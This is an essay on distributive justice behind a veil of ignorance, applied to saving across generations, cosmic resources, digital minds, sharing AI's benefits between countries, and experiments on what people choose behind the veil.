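The first method gives a generation with a one-in-a-million chance of existing as much weight as one that is certain to exist. It can also lead to a plan that is worse for everybody. Suppose option A gives the first generation 10 if a coin lands heads and 2 if it lands tails, with no second generation. Option B gives the first generation 11 on heads, also with no second generation. On tails, the first generation can either take 3 and have no successors, or take 7 and have a second generation that gets 1. The chooser would take the 7 and the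 1, because their average is 4. Foreseeing this, she values option B at 5, the average of the 9 that the first generation can expect and the 1 that the second would get. She therefore picks option A, which she values at 6. But she could have chosen B and then taken the 3 on tails, which would have given the first generation 11 or 3 instead of 10 or 2.

The second method is Thomas's version of average utilitarianism, and it fails in a similar example. The third method avoids this problem, so Gustafsson and Mogensen conclude that the parties would maximise the expected average welfare of everyone who ever lives.

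One awkward result is that the parties would be indifferent between Thomas's two gambles, although one is plainly better. Gustafsson and Mogensen reply that self-interested parties have no reason to care about moral intuitions. But they admit that these intuitions may count against deriving justice from what such parties would choose.

### One hundred units and two generations

An invented example shows how much the rules differ when everyone is certain to exist. The first of two equally large generations inherits 100 units of resources, uses c of them and saves the rest. Each unit saved grows to 10, so the second generation gets 10 × (100 − c) units.

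If welfare is simply the number of units used, the average rises with every unit saved, so the first generation should use nothing. If welfare is the logarithm of the units used, the average is highest when c = 50. Maximin makes the two generations equal, so c = 10 × (100 − c), which gives about 90.9. The last two columns suppose that the later generation also has 100 units of its own:

| Rule | First generation | Later generation | First (later has its own 100) | Later (has its own 100) |
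|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, linear welfare | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,100 |
| Average, logarithmic welfare | 50 | 500 | 55 | 550 |
| Maximin | 90.9 | 90.9 | 100 | 100 |

If the later generation has its own 100 units, it can never be the worse off of the two, so maximin requires no saving. Rawls had this situation in mind when he refused to apply maximin to savings. A finite stock is different because the later generation has nothing unless the first leaves it something.

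With more than two generations, the first could use 90 units and leave 10, which would grow back to 100, and every later generation could do the same forever. Each generation would then pass on exactly what it inherited, so by Gosseries's definition it would neither save nor dissave. Under maximin, an endless series of generations would settle on using 90 units each, close to the 90.9 for two generations. This result depends on the unused units always growing, and a stock of stars does not grow back.

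### Reaching galaxies before using them

The expansion of the universe steadily carries distant galaxies beyond the reach of any spacecraft. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) note in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that the earlier a civilisation starts to spread, the larger the volume it can settle.

Suppose, for illustration, that each year of delay puts one in five billion reachable galaxies out of range. Forethought counts 20 billion such galaxies, so four would be lost each year. Taking a century to decide how to divide them would put 400 out of reach, or 0.000002% of the total. Someone with satiable values would not notice the loss. Even a total utilitarian should accept it if the delay made good use of the rest just slightly more likely.

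A generation could send out probes to secure distant galaxies early and still leave nearly all of their matter for later. The savings question is then mostly about when to use resources that somebody already controls.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues propose an extreme form of saving. They were trying to explain why we see no aliens, and they suggest that advanced civilisations may be aestivating, which means sleeping through a hot season. The argument is based on Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that a computer must give off to erase one bit of information:

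**E > k × T × ln 2**

Here k is a physical constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings, so the same energy allows more erasures when it is colder. Clever designs can avoid most erasures, but even the best computer must sometimes erase information to correct errors. The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. It should fall to a minimum of about 10^-30 degrees in roughly 1.4 trillion years, and a unit of energy would then allow about 10^30 times as much computing. Without that minimum, it might always be better to wait a little longer. Beard and Kaczmarek describe a miser with this problem, who grows very rich while living in poverty.

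Sandberg and colleagues point out that a digital civilisation could pause itself and experience a trillion-year wait as an instant, so even somewhat impatient minds might accept it. The larger worry is that something goes wrong in the meantime. If welfare rises linearly with resources, a multiplier of 10^30 makes the wait worthwhile only if the yearly chance of losing everything is below about one in 20 billion. According to Beard and Kaczmarek, the economist Nicholas Stern assumed a yearly risk of human extinction of one in a thousand. Sandberg and colleagues expect mature civilisations to have reduced such risks to a minimum, but that minimum would have to be extraordinarily low.

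Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, deny that waiting brings any such reward. Sandberg and colleagues assume that a computer has to dump its disorder into the background radiation. But today's universe is full of matter that is far from its most disordered state, such as hot objects near cold ones. An engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power the erasures and put the disorder into the cold one. This uses up one bit of order for each bit erased, whatever the temperature of space, so waiting does not reduce the amount needed.

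Waiting would help only after a civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up the order in it. Bennett and colleagues think that, until then, the cooling of space is an extra reason to gain control of matter early, even matter that seems useless. They warn that their model of the universe is crude, and that a more realistic one might undermine both sides' conclusions. Still, the rebuttal seems strong enough that nobody should plan around a factor of 10^30.

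The first generation's share of the 100 units depends on the size of this multiplier in different ways under each rule:

| Each saved unit becomes | Average, linear welfare | Average, logarithmic welfare | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | Any amount | 50 | 50 |
| 10 units | 0 | 50 | 90.9 |
| 10^30 units | 0 | 50 | Almost 100 |

If Sandberg and colleagues are right, the first generation can use nearly everything under maximin, because tiny savings would make later people equally well off. If Bennett and colleagues are right, most stored matter is worth about as much later as it is now, so maximin splits it evenly. Someone who thinks welfare rises in proportion to resources would save everything in the first case and not care when people use it in the second. If welfare is logarithmic, the split is the same in both cases.

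### People who are their own successors

Rawls's savings problem assumes that people die before they benefit from what they save. A digital mind with no fixed lifespan might live long enough to benefit. She would then have a reason to save even if she learned that she belonged to the first generation, without needing affection for descendants or evidential decision theory to motivate her. The objection that one person's gain cannot make up for another's loss would also no longer apply, because both the loss and the gain would be hers.

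However, self-interest does not make her share with anyone born later. In the example, a first generation that lived on could pause, wake up to 1,000 units and keep them all. Suppose instead that it has to divide its grown savings equally with a new generation of the same size, so that each unit saved gives 5 to the survivors and 5 to the newcomers. If each person's total use over her life is what matters, maximin now requires the first generation to save everything, and both groups end up with 500. When the first generation was mortal, maximin required it to use about 91% at once.

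This assumes that the person who wakes up is the one who saved. After a million years of new experiences, she might share almost no memories or values with her earlier self, so saving for her could be much like saving for a stranger. In that case, the answer for two separate generations would apply.

Short-lived people may also live alongside the long-lived ones. A human who lives eighty years gains nothing from a plan to start using resources in the distant future, so a chooser who might turn out to be that human would insist on using some resources now. On the invented welfare curve in the running case, this would leave almost everything for later, because the humans alive today would do very well on 0.01% of all resources.

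## One veil for the world or one for each country

So far the chooser has divided a single pool of resources among everyone with a claim to it. But governments tax income and enforce property rights within their borders, and a country that built the most capable AI would control most of the proceeds. Whether its people owe foreigners a share depends partly on whether the veil hides a person's nationality.

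### A second veil for whole societies

Rawls uses the original position twice. First, the members of a single society choose principles for its institutions, including the difference principle. Then representatives of whole societies, which he calls peoples, choose rules for how those societies treat one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013), these representatives do not know how large, rich or powerful their country is.

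Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* (1999) proposes eight principles that representatives of peoples could accept. Most resemble existing international law, such as keeping treaties, respecting human rights, staying out of other countries' affairs and fighting only in self-defence. The last is a duty to assist peoples whose circumstances prevent them from having a just or decent political system. The duty ends once a society can sustain such a system, even if it remains much poorer than its neighbours.

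The representatives do not ask for a global difference principle because each wants only enough resources for just institutions at home and knows that her country has enough. Rawls also thinks that a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and institutions. He considers inequality between countries unjust only if it has unjust effects on relations among countries or their members.

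The philosopher Thomas Pogge doubts that this set-up supports even the duty of assistance. In *"Assisting" the Global Poor* (2004), he points out that the second veil covers only liberal and decent peoples. Their representatives might agree to help one another in bad times, but none of them could turn out to represent a society too poor for just institutions, so they have little self-interested reason to help such a society.

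### The case for a single global veil

In the 1970s, the philosopher Charles Beitz argued that trade, investment and international rules had already turned the world into one scheme of cooperation. He thought that if principles of justice set fair terms for cooperation, the parties behind the veil should not know their nationality. He argued that they would then choose the difference principle for the whole world, for the same reasons they would choose it for a single country. The principle would apply to people, not countries, so it could also require transfers from rich people in poor countries.

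Pogge (1994), in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, asks what could justify letting national borders matter so much. Rawls had compared them to the boundaries between American states, which are historically arbitrary but still useful. Pogge answers that being born in Kansas rather than Iowa hardly matters, while being born Mexican rather than American matters a great deal. In *Rawls on International Justice* (2001), he also asks why arguments that fail against the difference principle within a country should succeed against applying it internationally.

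Beitz's separate argument about natural resources would hold even if countries never traded. A talent is part of the person who has it, but oil is in the ground until somebody takes it, and nobody deserves to have been born on top of it. Representatives who did not know whether their country had any oil would therefore agree to redistribute some of the benefits. Beitz starts from an equal claim for every person and allows departures from equality that help the worst off.

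Pogge turned a similar idea into a global resources tax. Saudi Arabia, for example, would keep full control of its oil and could leave it in the ground, but would pay a tax on whatever it extracted. Buyers in countries such as Japan would bear part of the cost through higher prices. The money would go to the world's poorest people, preferably through their governments, though a facilitating body could withhold it from corrupt ones. Pogge compares humanity's stake to preferred stock, which pays a dividend but gives no control. He argues that Rawls's own second veil could accommodate such a tax, so someone can reject a global original position and still accept the tax.

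### Shared government and national choice

One reply is that trading partners do not owe each other what fellow citizens do. The political philosopher Brian Barry noted that people traded pottery and weapons in prehistoric times without forming a single cooperative enterprise. Thomas Nagel thinks citizens are owed a justification for inequalities because their state imposes laws on them by force and in their name. *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* summarises the implication that there can be no global justice without a global state. An awkward consequence of Nagel's view is that a rich country could avoid duties of justice by refusing to build shared institutions with poorer ones.

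In *Against Global Egalitarianism*, the political theorist David Miller (2005) objects mainly to global equality of opportunity, the idea that equally talented and motivated people should have equivalent chances wherever they are born. He doubts that anyone could measure this. If one village has a football pitch and another has a tennis court, most people would call their opportunities equal, but not if one has a school and the other has a church. He argues that people rely on a shared culture to judge which goods can replace each other, and that the world as a whole has no such culture. AI could create extreme gaps in opportunity, however, and Miller concedes that comparisons are easier when the gap is extreme.

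His other objection is harder to answer. Even if all countries started out equal, some would choose growth and others leisure or a cleaner environment, and equality would soon disappear. New people are always being born, so there is no single moment to reset everyone's starting point. To keep countries equal, a central authority would have to make every important decision for them. Rawls makes a related argument from national choices. It is a good argument against constantly restoring equality, but a modest tax or a guaranteed minimum would leave countries plenty of choices.

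Miller himself accepts three global duties: to respect human rights, not to exploit the vulnerable, and to give every community the opportunity for self-determination and social justice.

Rawls also resists a global veil because some decent societies do not share liberal values. Chen (2023), in *Rawls and the Global Original Position*, replies that accepting the procedure is different from accepting any principle it might produce.

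### What AI would change in the dispute

Rawls's view about the causes of wealth looks less secure if income depends on access to advanced chips and models. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI use, describes these as highly concentrated in a handful of rich countries, the "Compute North". Countries in the "Compute South" have to rent chips from the North and cannot set the taxes on those chips. A well-governed country could stay poor because it had no chips. A follower of Rawls could answer that chips are not a natural resource, and that good universities, courts and capital markets helped produce them. That is a fair point about how some countries gained their lead, but it would be a weak defence of permanent inequality if a lead of a few months decided who got nearly everything.

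Poor countries might also lose their usual way of catching up. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* cites a warning by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI could undo development strategies based on cheap labour. The economist Roger Myerson (2026) argues in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that AI could in principle replace any job people can do over the internet. That would include much of the office work that companies now send to lower-wage countries.

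The duty of assistance assumes that a society can support itself once its institutions are sound. But a country with honest courts and fair elections might be unable to pay for them if it had nothing to sell. The duty would then resume and might never end. Miller's appeal to national responsibility also weakens, because voters in a textile-exporting country did not choose to have foreign machines make their work worthless.

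AI also depends on people in many countries. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) lists workers, users, data, supply chains, public research and natural resources among the possible sources of AI's value, and denies that the country hosting a leading AI company has the only legitimate claim to that company's profits. This supports Beitz's view of the world as one cooperative scheme, at least while the technology is being built. But later, an AI-rich country might produce everything it needs with its own machines and minerals. If claims depended on continuing cooperation, foreigners would lose theirs just as the gains became enormous. They could still appeal to their past contributions, or to Beitz's argument about natural resources.

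Unequal power is also a problem, even for people who do not care about equality itself. Miller observes that real negotiators cannot go behind a veil of ignorance, so a fair deal requires each side to have about as much to gain or lose as the others. A country whose machines made everything it needed would lose almost nothing if the talks failed.

### What an AI-rich country would have to pay

In the foreign-aid example from Bostrom and colleagues, a state could give everyone an excellent life for 0.1% of its output. That state would have to be extraordinarily rich. Suppose it has 1 billion of the world's 10 billion humans, and an excellent life costs $40,000 a year, the basic income in their other example. Paying that to 9 billion foreigners would cost $360 trillion a year. For that to be 0.1% of the state's output, its output would have to be $360 quadrillion, which is about 4,400 times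 world output in 2017, or roughly twelve doublings. If the state's output were $6 quadrillion, 0.1% would give each foreigner only about $670.

Suppose also that everyone outside the rich state already has $10,000 a year. The figures in the table are invented, and leave out digital minds and any effect of transfers on production:

| Scheme | Paid abroad each year | Share of the state's output | Income of each foreigner |
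|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of assistance, with 2 billion people in struggling societies needing $5,000 each | $10 trillion | 0.003% | $15,000 for those 2 billion, $10,000 for the rest |
| Duty of assistance, once all societies have just institutions | Nothing | 0% | $10,000 |
| Resources tax of 1%, if resources make up a tenth of output | $360 trillion | 0.1% | $50,000 on average |
| Global difference principle | $324 quadrillion | 90% | $36 million |

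The average-utility rule would also give everyone $36 million if all humans got the same welfare from the same income and each extra dollar added less welfare than the last. So for humans in different countries, the number of veils can matter much more than the choice between maximin and the average-utility rule.

The difference between giving 0.1% and giving 10% is unimportant only if people gain very little from money beyond the first $50,000. On the running case's invented curve, giving 0.1% instead of nothing adds 1.7 points to each foreigner's welfare. Giving 10% instead of 0.1% adds another 4.8 points and takes only 0.1 points from each of the state's own people. Still, the 0.1% proposal would be far easier to get through a parliament than one for 90%.

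Digital minds make a national veil more restrictive. Suppose all 990 billion digital minds in the running example are hosted in the rich state, count as its members and share its resources with its 1 billion humans. Under the average-utility rule, a national veil gives those humans a welfare of 90.1 and leaves the other 9 billion humans with nothing. A global veil gives all 10 billion humans 90.1 and lowers each digital mind's welfare by only about 0.01 points.

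### Compensation for people who bear the risk

Bostrom and colleagues have another argument for sharing, which depends less on how many veils there are. Building superintelligence might kill everyone, including people who had no say in it. Their example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but shares the risk. They argue that if things go well, fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits in proportion to that risk. Even someone who thinks distributive justice stops at the border can accept this, because the builders are putting her in danger.

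They generalise the idea as the Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider arranging compensation for the chance of harm, especially when the victims would be dead and so couldn't be compensated afterwards. For example, if the chance of death were 1% and a life were worth $1 million, each person would be due $10,000. For 9 billion foreigners, that comes to $90 trillion, or 0.025% of one year's output in the example above.

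Setting a price on a life is the difficult part. Poor people usually accept less money for taking a risk because they need it more, so a price based on what they would accept would make it cheapest to endanger the poorest. A chooser behind a global veil would not know whether she was poor, so she would have good reason to reject such a price. She might also want a say in whether anyone took the risk at all, which a payment does not give her.

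Bostrom and colleagues warn that charging people for every risk they create, without crediting them for benefits to others, could discourage useful experiments. An AI developer could reasonably ask to count cheap medicines for the girl's village towards what it owed her, but not profits that stayed in its own country.

### Proposals for sharing across borders

In *International liberalism and distributive justice*, Beitz (1999) distinguishes three approaches that also help to sort recent AI proposals. Social liberalism treats countries as the basic units and supports transfers that sustain just institutions in each. A redistributive form of laissez-faire liberalism corrects for unequal appropriation of natural resources. Cosmopolitan liberalism starts from individuals, wherever they live.

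*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy as an example of a policy meant partly to keep the economic value of AI-driven discoveries within the country. Rawls's scheme permits this if Canada also meets its duty of assistance, but a global difference principle would permit it only if it helped the world's poorest.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers efforts to speed up other countries' access to the benefits of AI. In a summary of the same title, Clare, Manning and Dennis divide the options into sharing resources, sharing access and sharing profits. Sharing computing power or access to models fits social liberalism best, since a country could use them to build up its own economy and then need no further help. Sharing profits is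 more flexible, because a fund could stop paying once a country's institutions were just, or pay every poor person in the world indefinitely.

*Position* argues for usage-based taxes on AI that would benefit both the Compute North and the Compute South. The taxes would apply to tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. Each country could tax the AI used within its borders without hosting any chips, but each government would still keep its own revenue. If people in a poor country each spend $20 a year on AI and the tax is 10%, their government collects $2 per person, which is too little to replace a lost export industry.

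*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* mentions several other routes without choosing between them, including royalties, treaties, internationally governed funds and formulas for allocating profits among countries. Royalties for data or minerals would reward contributors, so a country that supplied neither could get nothing, however poor it was. An international fund could pay according to need and comes closest to a global veil, though it would still depend on rich states for money.

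In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) stress that rivalry between the United States and China strongly affects how the benefits of AI spread. They contrast leaving that spread to markets with deliberate schemes such as the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to share extreme profits. Rivalry might make a government more generous to potential allies, but a country with nothing to offer either side would gain little. Under any of the principles above, its people's claims would not depend on the country's usefulness as an ally.

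### Resources beyond Earth

Space differs from oil or chips because no country owns it. Under the Outer Space Treaty, in force since 1967, no state may appropriate any part of space by claiming sovereignty, occupying it or any other means. The treaty also requires states to explore and use space for the benefit of all countries. Beitz observed that cooperation in places like the sea and outer space could create new wealth to which no society would have a prior claim. Rawls's defence of national wealth, which appeals to a country's political culture, has much less force here because no political culture produced the distant stars.

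The case for starting from equal claims is therefore strong even without a global difference principle, but the shares depend greatly on whether the claims belong to people or to countries. Dividing Forethought's 20 billion reachable galaxies equally among the 10 billion humans in the running case would give each person two. Dividing them among the 193 members of the United Nations would give each country about 104 million. Tuvalu, with roughly 10,000 people, would get about 10,000 galaxies per person, while India would get one for every 14 people. A chooser who did not know her nationality would have little reason to accept the division by country.

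Pogge's tax would suit space well. Whoever developed a star system could control it and keep most of the proceeds, but would pay everyone else a dividend for taking it out of common use. This would require a new agreement, because countries disagree about whether the Outer Space Treaty's ban on appropriation covers material that a company extracts. A 2015 American law lets US citizens own what they mine from asteroids. The 1979 Moon Agreement treats the resources of the Moon and other bodies in the solar system as the common heritage of mankind, but no major space power has ratified it. A state can also leave the Outer Space Treaty on a year's notice.

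## What people choose in veil-of-ignorance experiments

Rawls and Harsanyi each relied on argument alone to determine what a rational person would choose behind the veil. Since the 1980s, researchers have asked people, mostly students and online volunteers, to make versions of this choice. The results cannot settle the philosophical dispute, but they are the best available evidence about which rules people would agree to.

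### Four rules for sharing income

The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer ran the best-known experiments. In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) tested two predictions they drew from Rawls: that people behind a veil would agree unanimously on a principle of justice, and that they would choose the difference principle, which the experiment treated as maximin.

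Students in groups of five compared four rules for distributing income. The invented incomes in this table show how each rule can favour a different society:

| Society | Lowest income | Highest income | Average | Rule that picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10,000 | $60,000 | $32,000 | Highest average |
| B | $16,000 | $50,000 | $29,000 | Highest average with a floor of $15,000 |
| C | $13,000 | $32,000 | $25,000 | Highest average with a gap of at most $20,000 |
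| D | $18,000 | $28,000 | $22,000 | Maximin |

Participants first studied the rules on their own. Each group then discussed them and looked for one that every member could accept. If a group wanted an income floor or a limit on the gap between incomes, it also had to set the amount. Members drew their incomes at random only after this discussion, and were paid in proportion to what they drew. If a group failed to agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

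Frohlich and Oppenheimer ran such sessions in the United States, Canada and Poland. Of 81 groups, 63 chose the highest average with a floor, 10 chose the plain average, and 7 chose a limit on the gap. Rawls was right that people could agree on a principle, but only one group chose maximin, the principle he expected.

Later sessions with 470 participants at two American sites used four similar rules. On average, participants ranked the floor rule 1.59, where 1 is first and 4 is last. About 58% had already preferred the rule their group later chose.

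The floor rule's popularity is less informative than it looks, because the rule can work like the plain average or like maximin, depending on how high the floor is. Someone who leans towards Rawls and someone who leans towards Harsanyi can both vote for it and still disagree about how high the floor should be.

### Insurance or a taste for equality

People behind a veil of ignorance may choose an income floor to protect themselves, as they would by buying insurance, because they dislike inequality itself, or both. To separate these motives, experimenters compare choices made behind the veil with choices that carry the same risk but affect only the chooser.

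Heufer, Shachat and Xu, in *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance*, use matched pairs of problems to separate concern for equity from caution about risk. For illustration, a participant might choose between a certain $10 and a coin toss that pays her either $4 or $20. In one version, the choice affects only her. In the other, a second participant also gets $10 if she takes the certain amount, and if she tosses the coin, one of them gets $4 and the other $20. Her own chances and payoffs are the same in both versions. If she tosses the coin when alone but takes the $10 when paired, caution about her own money cannot explain the difference.

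Schildberg-Hörisch (2010), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, found that people chose more equal divisions behind a veil than in front of it, although only a minority chose the division that maximin requires. Many wanted equality for its own sake as well as for insurance. An earlier version of the paper reports that men mostly wanted insurance, while women also cared about equality.

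The earlier version also uses the results to answer a standard utilitarian criticism that anyone who follows maximin must be infinitely averse to risk. A person with ordinary caution can make the same choices if she cares enough about equality. This defends the participants well but doesn't help Rawls much, because the parties in his original position take no interest in one another and so cannot have this motive.

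Other evidence favours Harsanyi. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) reports that the philosopher Justin Bruner gave participants a variety of distributions and found that they preferred the largest total to maximin. But simple adding did badly in the paper's own experiment, which had 102 people in each condition. Participants judged which of three health proposals was the best compromise between three groups of equal size. In one example, one proposal would save two groups $101 per medical visit and the third group $1, while another would save every group $51. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), and the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

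When the two methods disagreed, participants strongly preferred the proposal with the larger product. Maximising a product gives the same result as maximising a sum of logarithms, the compromise suggested earlier for two insatiable value systems. However, participants judged these proposals as outsiders, not from behind a veil. The two methods also disagreed in only about 17% of the cases that Moore and colleagues generated from random numbers.

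### Dilemmas about saving lives

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, tested whether reasoning behind the veil changes people's later moral judgments. They ran seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. One used the well-known footbridge dilemma, in which relatively few people approve of pushing someone off a footbridge into the path of a runaway trolley to stop it from killing five others.

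Some participants first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six people in the dilemma, and answered purely out of self-interest. Pushing would give them a five in six chance of living, and not pushing a one in six chance. They then judged the original dilemma, and were more likely to approve of pushing than participants who had judged it without doing this first. Similar shifts appeared in a medical dilemma, a self-driving car dilemma, and a real choice between donating to a more or a less effective charity.

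To test whether any exercise with probabilities makes people more calculating, researchers asked 735 people about a self-driving car that must either hit nine pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. One group imagined a one in ten chance of being the passenger, and the other a nine in ten chance. The first group gave more utilitarian answers afterwards, which suggests that the effect of veil-of-ignorance reasoning depends on having an equal chance of being each person involved.

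Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, used the same method for a hospital's last ventilator during the COVID-19 pandemic. A 65-year-old arrives first and a 25-year-old moments later, and whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80. Behind the veil, a participant has a 50% chance of being either patient. In a first study of 414 people, 53% of those who skipped the veil exercise thought it acceptable to save the younger patient, compared with 66% of those who did it. The team then repeated the study with 1,256 people:

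| Age of participant | Approve of saving the younger patient, no veil exercise | Approve after the veil exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |
| Everyone | 53% | 61% |

The exercise removed the difference between old and young, as a veil should, but only 37 of the people who did it were 60 or over. The researchers had excluded everyone who failed a comprehension check, and including them lowered the figure for the oldest group from 62% to 55%. The same team also ran the replication and recruited participants through the same website.

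In the larger study, 77% of participants behind the veil wanted the doctor to save the younger patient, but only 61% of the same people then called this morally acceptable. At least 16% therefore wanted something for themselves behind the veil that they did not call morally acceptable.

Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that their findings support consequentialist ethics, which judges acts by their results. That seems too strong, because the exercise tells participants that they have an equal chance of being anyone. This is Harsanyi's assumption, so it is not surprising that participants give his answer.

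The dilemmas also do not force a choice between maximizing the average and maximin. On the footbridge, the worst outcome is death whatever anyone does, so maximin favors neither choice. In the hospital, maximin also favors saving the younger patient, because dying at 25 is worse than dying at 65. The losing principles in these experiments are a ban on killing one person to save others and the rule of first come, first served.

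### Trading life satisfaction for equality

In the press article *Most people would sacrifice some life satisfaction*, Cooper, Fredrich and Poortinga of Cardiff University report that 87% of people would give up some of their own life satisfaction for more equality, and that the average person would accept a cut of about one point on a 0–10 scale to live in a society where everyone was equally satisfied. The article is based on *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025), which the journal *Social Indicators Research* published in 2026.

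The Cardiff team recruited 300 UK adults online, with quotas for age, sex and political party. Participants rated five imaginary lives. The best belonged to someone with a perfect job, a close family and a love of sport, and the worst to someone too ill to work and always lonely. The median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

Participants then faced two kinds of gamble between these lives. In the personal gambles, they decided whether to accept a risky medical treatment. In the societal gambles, they acted as policymakers and chose between giving everyone the same life and making some people better off and others worse off. They knew the policy would affect them too, but not whether they would gain or lose. Each gamble began with a one-in-two chance of the worse result. If the participant refused, the chance fell in steps to as low as one in a million.

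A typical gamble might raise someone from 6 to 8 or lower her to 4. When choosing for herself, the median participant refused the gamble if the chance of losing was one in two and accepted it at one in five. When choosing as a policymaker, she refused at one in five and accepted at one in ten. If the losers would die, she refused at one in ten and accepted at one in a hundred. Under maximin, she would refuse at any odds, and some participants did refuse every gamble with other people's lives.

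Overall, 79% of participants were averse to personal risk and 87% to inequality in society, and 73% were more cautious for society than for themselves. Someone who treated the choice of a society purely as a personal gamble would be equally cautious in both cases. The two aversions were still correlated (0.62). Ferrer-i-Carbonell and Ramos (2019) cite several earlier laboratory studies, which also found that people who dislike risk are more averse to inequality. Neither aversion was clearly related to politics in the Cardiff sample.

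The team calculated the one-point figure by combining participants' gambles with national statistics; no participant directly agreed to give up a point. Average life satisfaction in the UK is 7.45, and by one method the actual distribution is worth the same as everybody having 6.53, a difference of 0.92. Using the median participant instead of the mean gives a difference of 1.76. People tend to exaggerate tiny probabilities, and a typical correction for this lowers all the team's estimates of the difference to between 0.3 and 0.74.

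People give much less egalitarian answers when asked more directly. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked 2,068 UK adults how much other one-point gains in someone's life satisfaction are worth if a gain from 2 to 3 is worth 100. The median answer for a gain from 9 to 10 was 49. Layard and Oparina also compared the two studies by setting the value of a move from 2 to 4 at 100. On that scale, a move from 8 to 10 is worth more than 50 in their survey but only about 2 to 12 in the Cardiff gambles.

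A fifth of Layard and Oparina's respondents said the question made no sense to them, and this group showed no aversion to inequality. The public may therefore be somewhat more egalitarian than the median suggests, though this would not close the gap with Cardiff.

### How much the method matters in the running case

Both studies can be put on one scale. Suppose an extra point of welfare for someone who already has U points counts for **1 / U^α**. If α is 0, this is the average-utility rule, and as α grows without limit it approaches maximin. Layard and Oparina estimate an α of 0.48, which is very close to the square-root rule described earlier. On their comparison, the Cardiff gambles correspond to an α of roughly 2 to 3. In the running case, these values give:

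| α | Humans' share | Humans' share if digital minds are ten times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average utility) | 0.011% | 0.0011% |
| 0.5 | 0.012% | 0.0037% |
| 2 | 0.013% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 0.015% | 1.2% |
| Unlimited (maximin) | 3.6% | 90% |

It hardly matters which study is right in the original case, but in the tenfold case an α of 3 gives humans more than 300 times as much as an α of 0.5. The tenfold result extrapolates far beyond the evidence. Participants considered lives rated between 0 and 10, and on that scale the digital minds in the tenfold case would be close to 100.

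### What people accept and what is just

A rule that nearly everybody agrees on could still be unjust, so a vote cannot show that a rule is just. Huang and colleagues say that their ventilator findings cannot answer the moral question, but Frohlich and Oppenheimer hoped that consensus in the laboratory could bring cumulative progress in ethics.

Experiments are most relevant to Rawls's argument from the strains of commitment, which says that the parties may only choose principles they could live by. This argument is partly psychological because it depends on what people can live by. The choices of the 63 groups suggest that many people find it easier to accept maximizing the average with a guaranteed floor than to accept maximin. But these groups committed themselves only for an afternoon, while Rawls's parties have to live with their choice for life.

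These experiments also lack the conditions under which Rawls recommends maximin. Participants risk a smaller payment at worst, not slavery, and in most of the studies they know the odds, which Rawls's parties do not. Rawls could therefore accept that people rarely choose maximin in the laboratory and still expect them to choose it in the original position. The Cardiff participants became far more cautious when other people's lives were at stake, which fits his view, though those deaths were imaginary.

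The participants also know who they are. A pensioner can imagine being 25, but she still has her own memories and tastes, and will go home to her own life. Drawing incomes at random hides only how much money participants will get in the experiment.

Wording can change the answers too. Michaelson (2015), in *Biases in choices about fairness*, found that several biases known from risky choices also affect choices about fair distribution. Research on incomes has the same problem as research on life satisfaction. Layard and Oparina report that α is usually between 0.1 and 0.5 when researchers ask about taking money from a richer person to give to a poorer one, but ranges from 1 to over 3 when they ask people to compare whole societies.

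Thinking behind a veil does not always lead people to agree. UniDistance, a Swiss university, reports an experiment in which stating their moral views behind a veil made people less selfish but more polarised, because some favoured equality and others efficiency. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups may have agreed because they had to talk to each other and could settle on a floor as a compromise between the two.

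### An experiment on the long-run division

No participant in these studies had to imagine being a digital mind or dividing up star systems. To test this, researchers could start with the four rows of the running case and tell half the participants that there are 990 billion digital minds and the other half that there are 990. As in the earlier comparison of the two rules, this number should change the choices of participants who follow the average-utility rule but not those of participants who follow maximin.

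Many people would probably ignore the difference between 990 and 990 billion, which would make them look like followers of maximin. Changing the welfare of the worst-off position would help distinguish them from real followers, who would respond to the change.

A second comparison would test Rawls's objection to using probabilities. Some participants would learn their exact chance of being human, and others would learn only that the future might contain any number of digital minds. If maximin were much more popular in the second group, the earlier experiments would have underestimated its appeal by giving people the odds.

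Describing the lives would be harder. Participants would have to judge a digital mind's life by that mind's own tastes, as Harsanyi requires. Researchers could first ask them to rate several such lives, as the Cardiff team did with human ones, and check whether they gave lower ratings just because a life was unfamiliar. Participants can't receive the galaxies they divide, but their choices could at least direct a real donation, as in one of the experiments by Huang, Greene and Bazerman.

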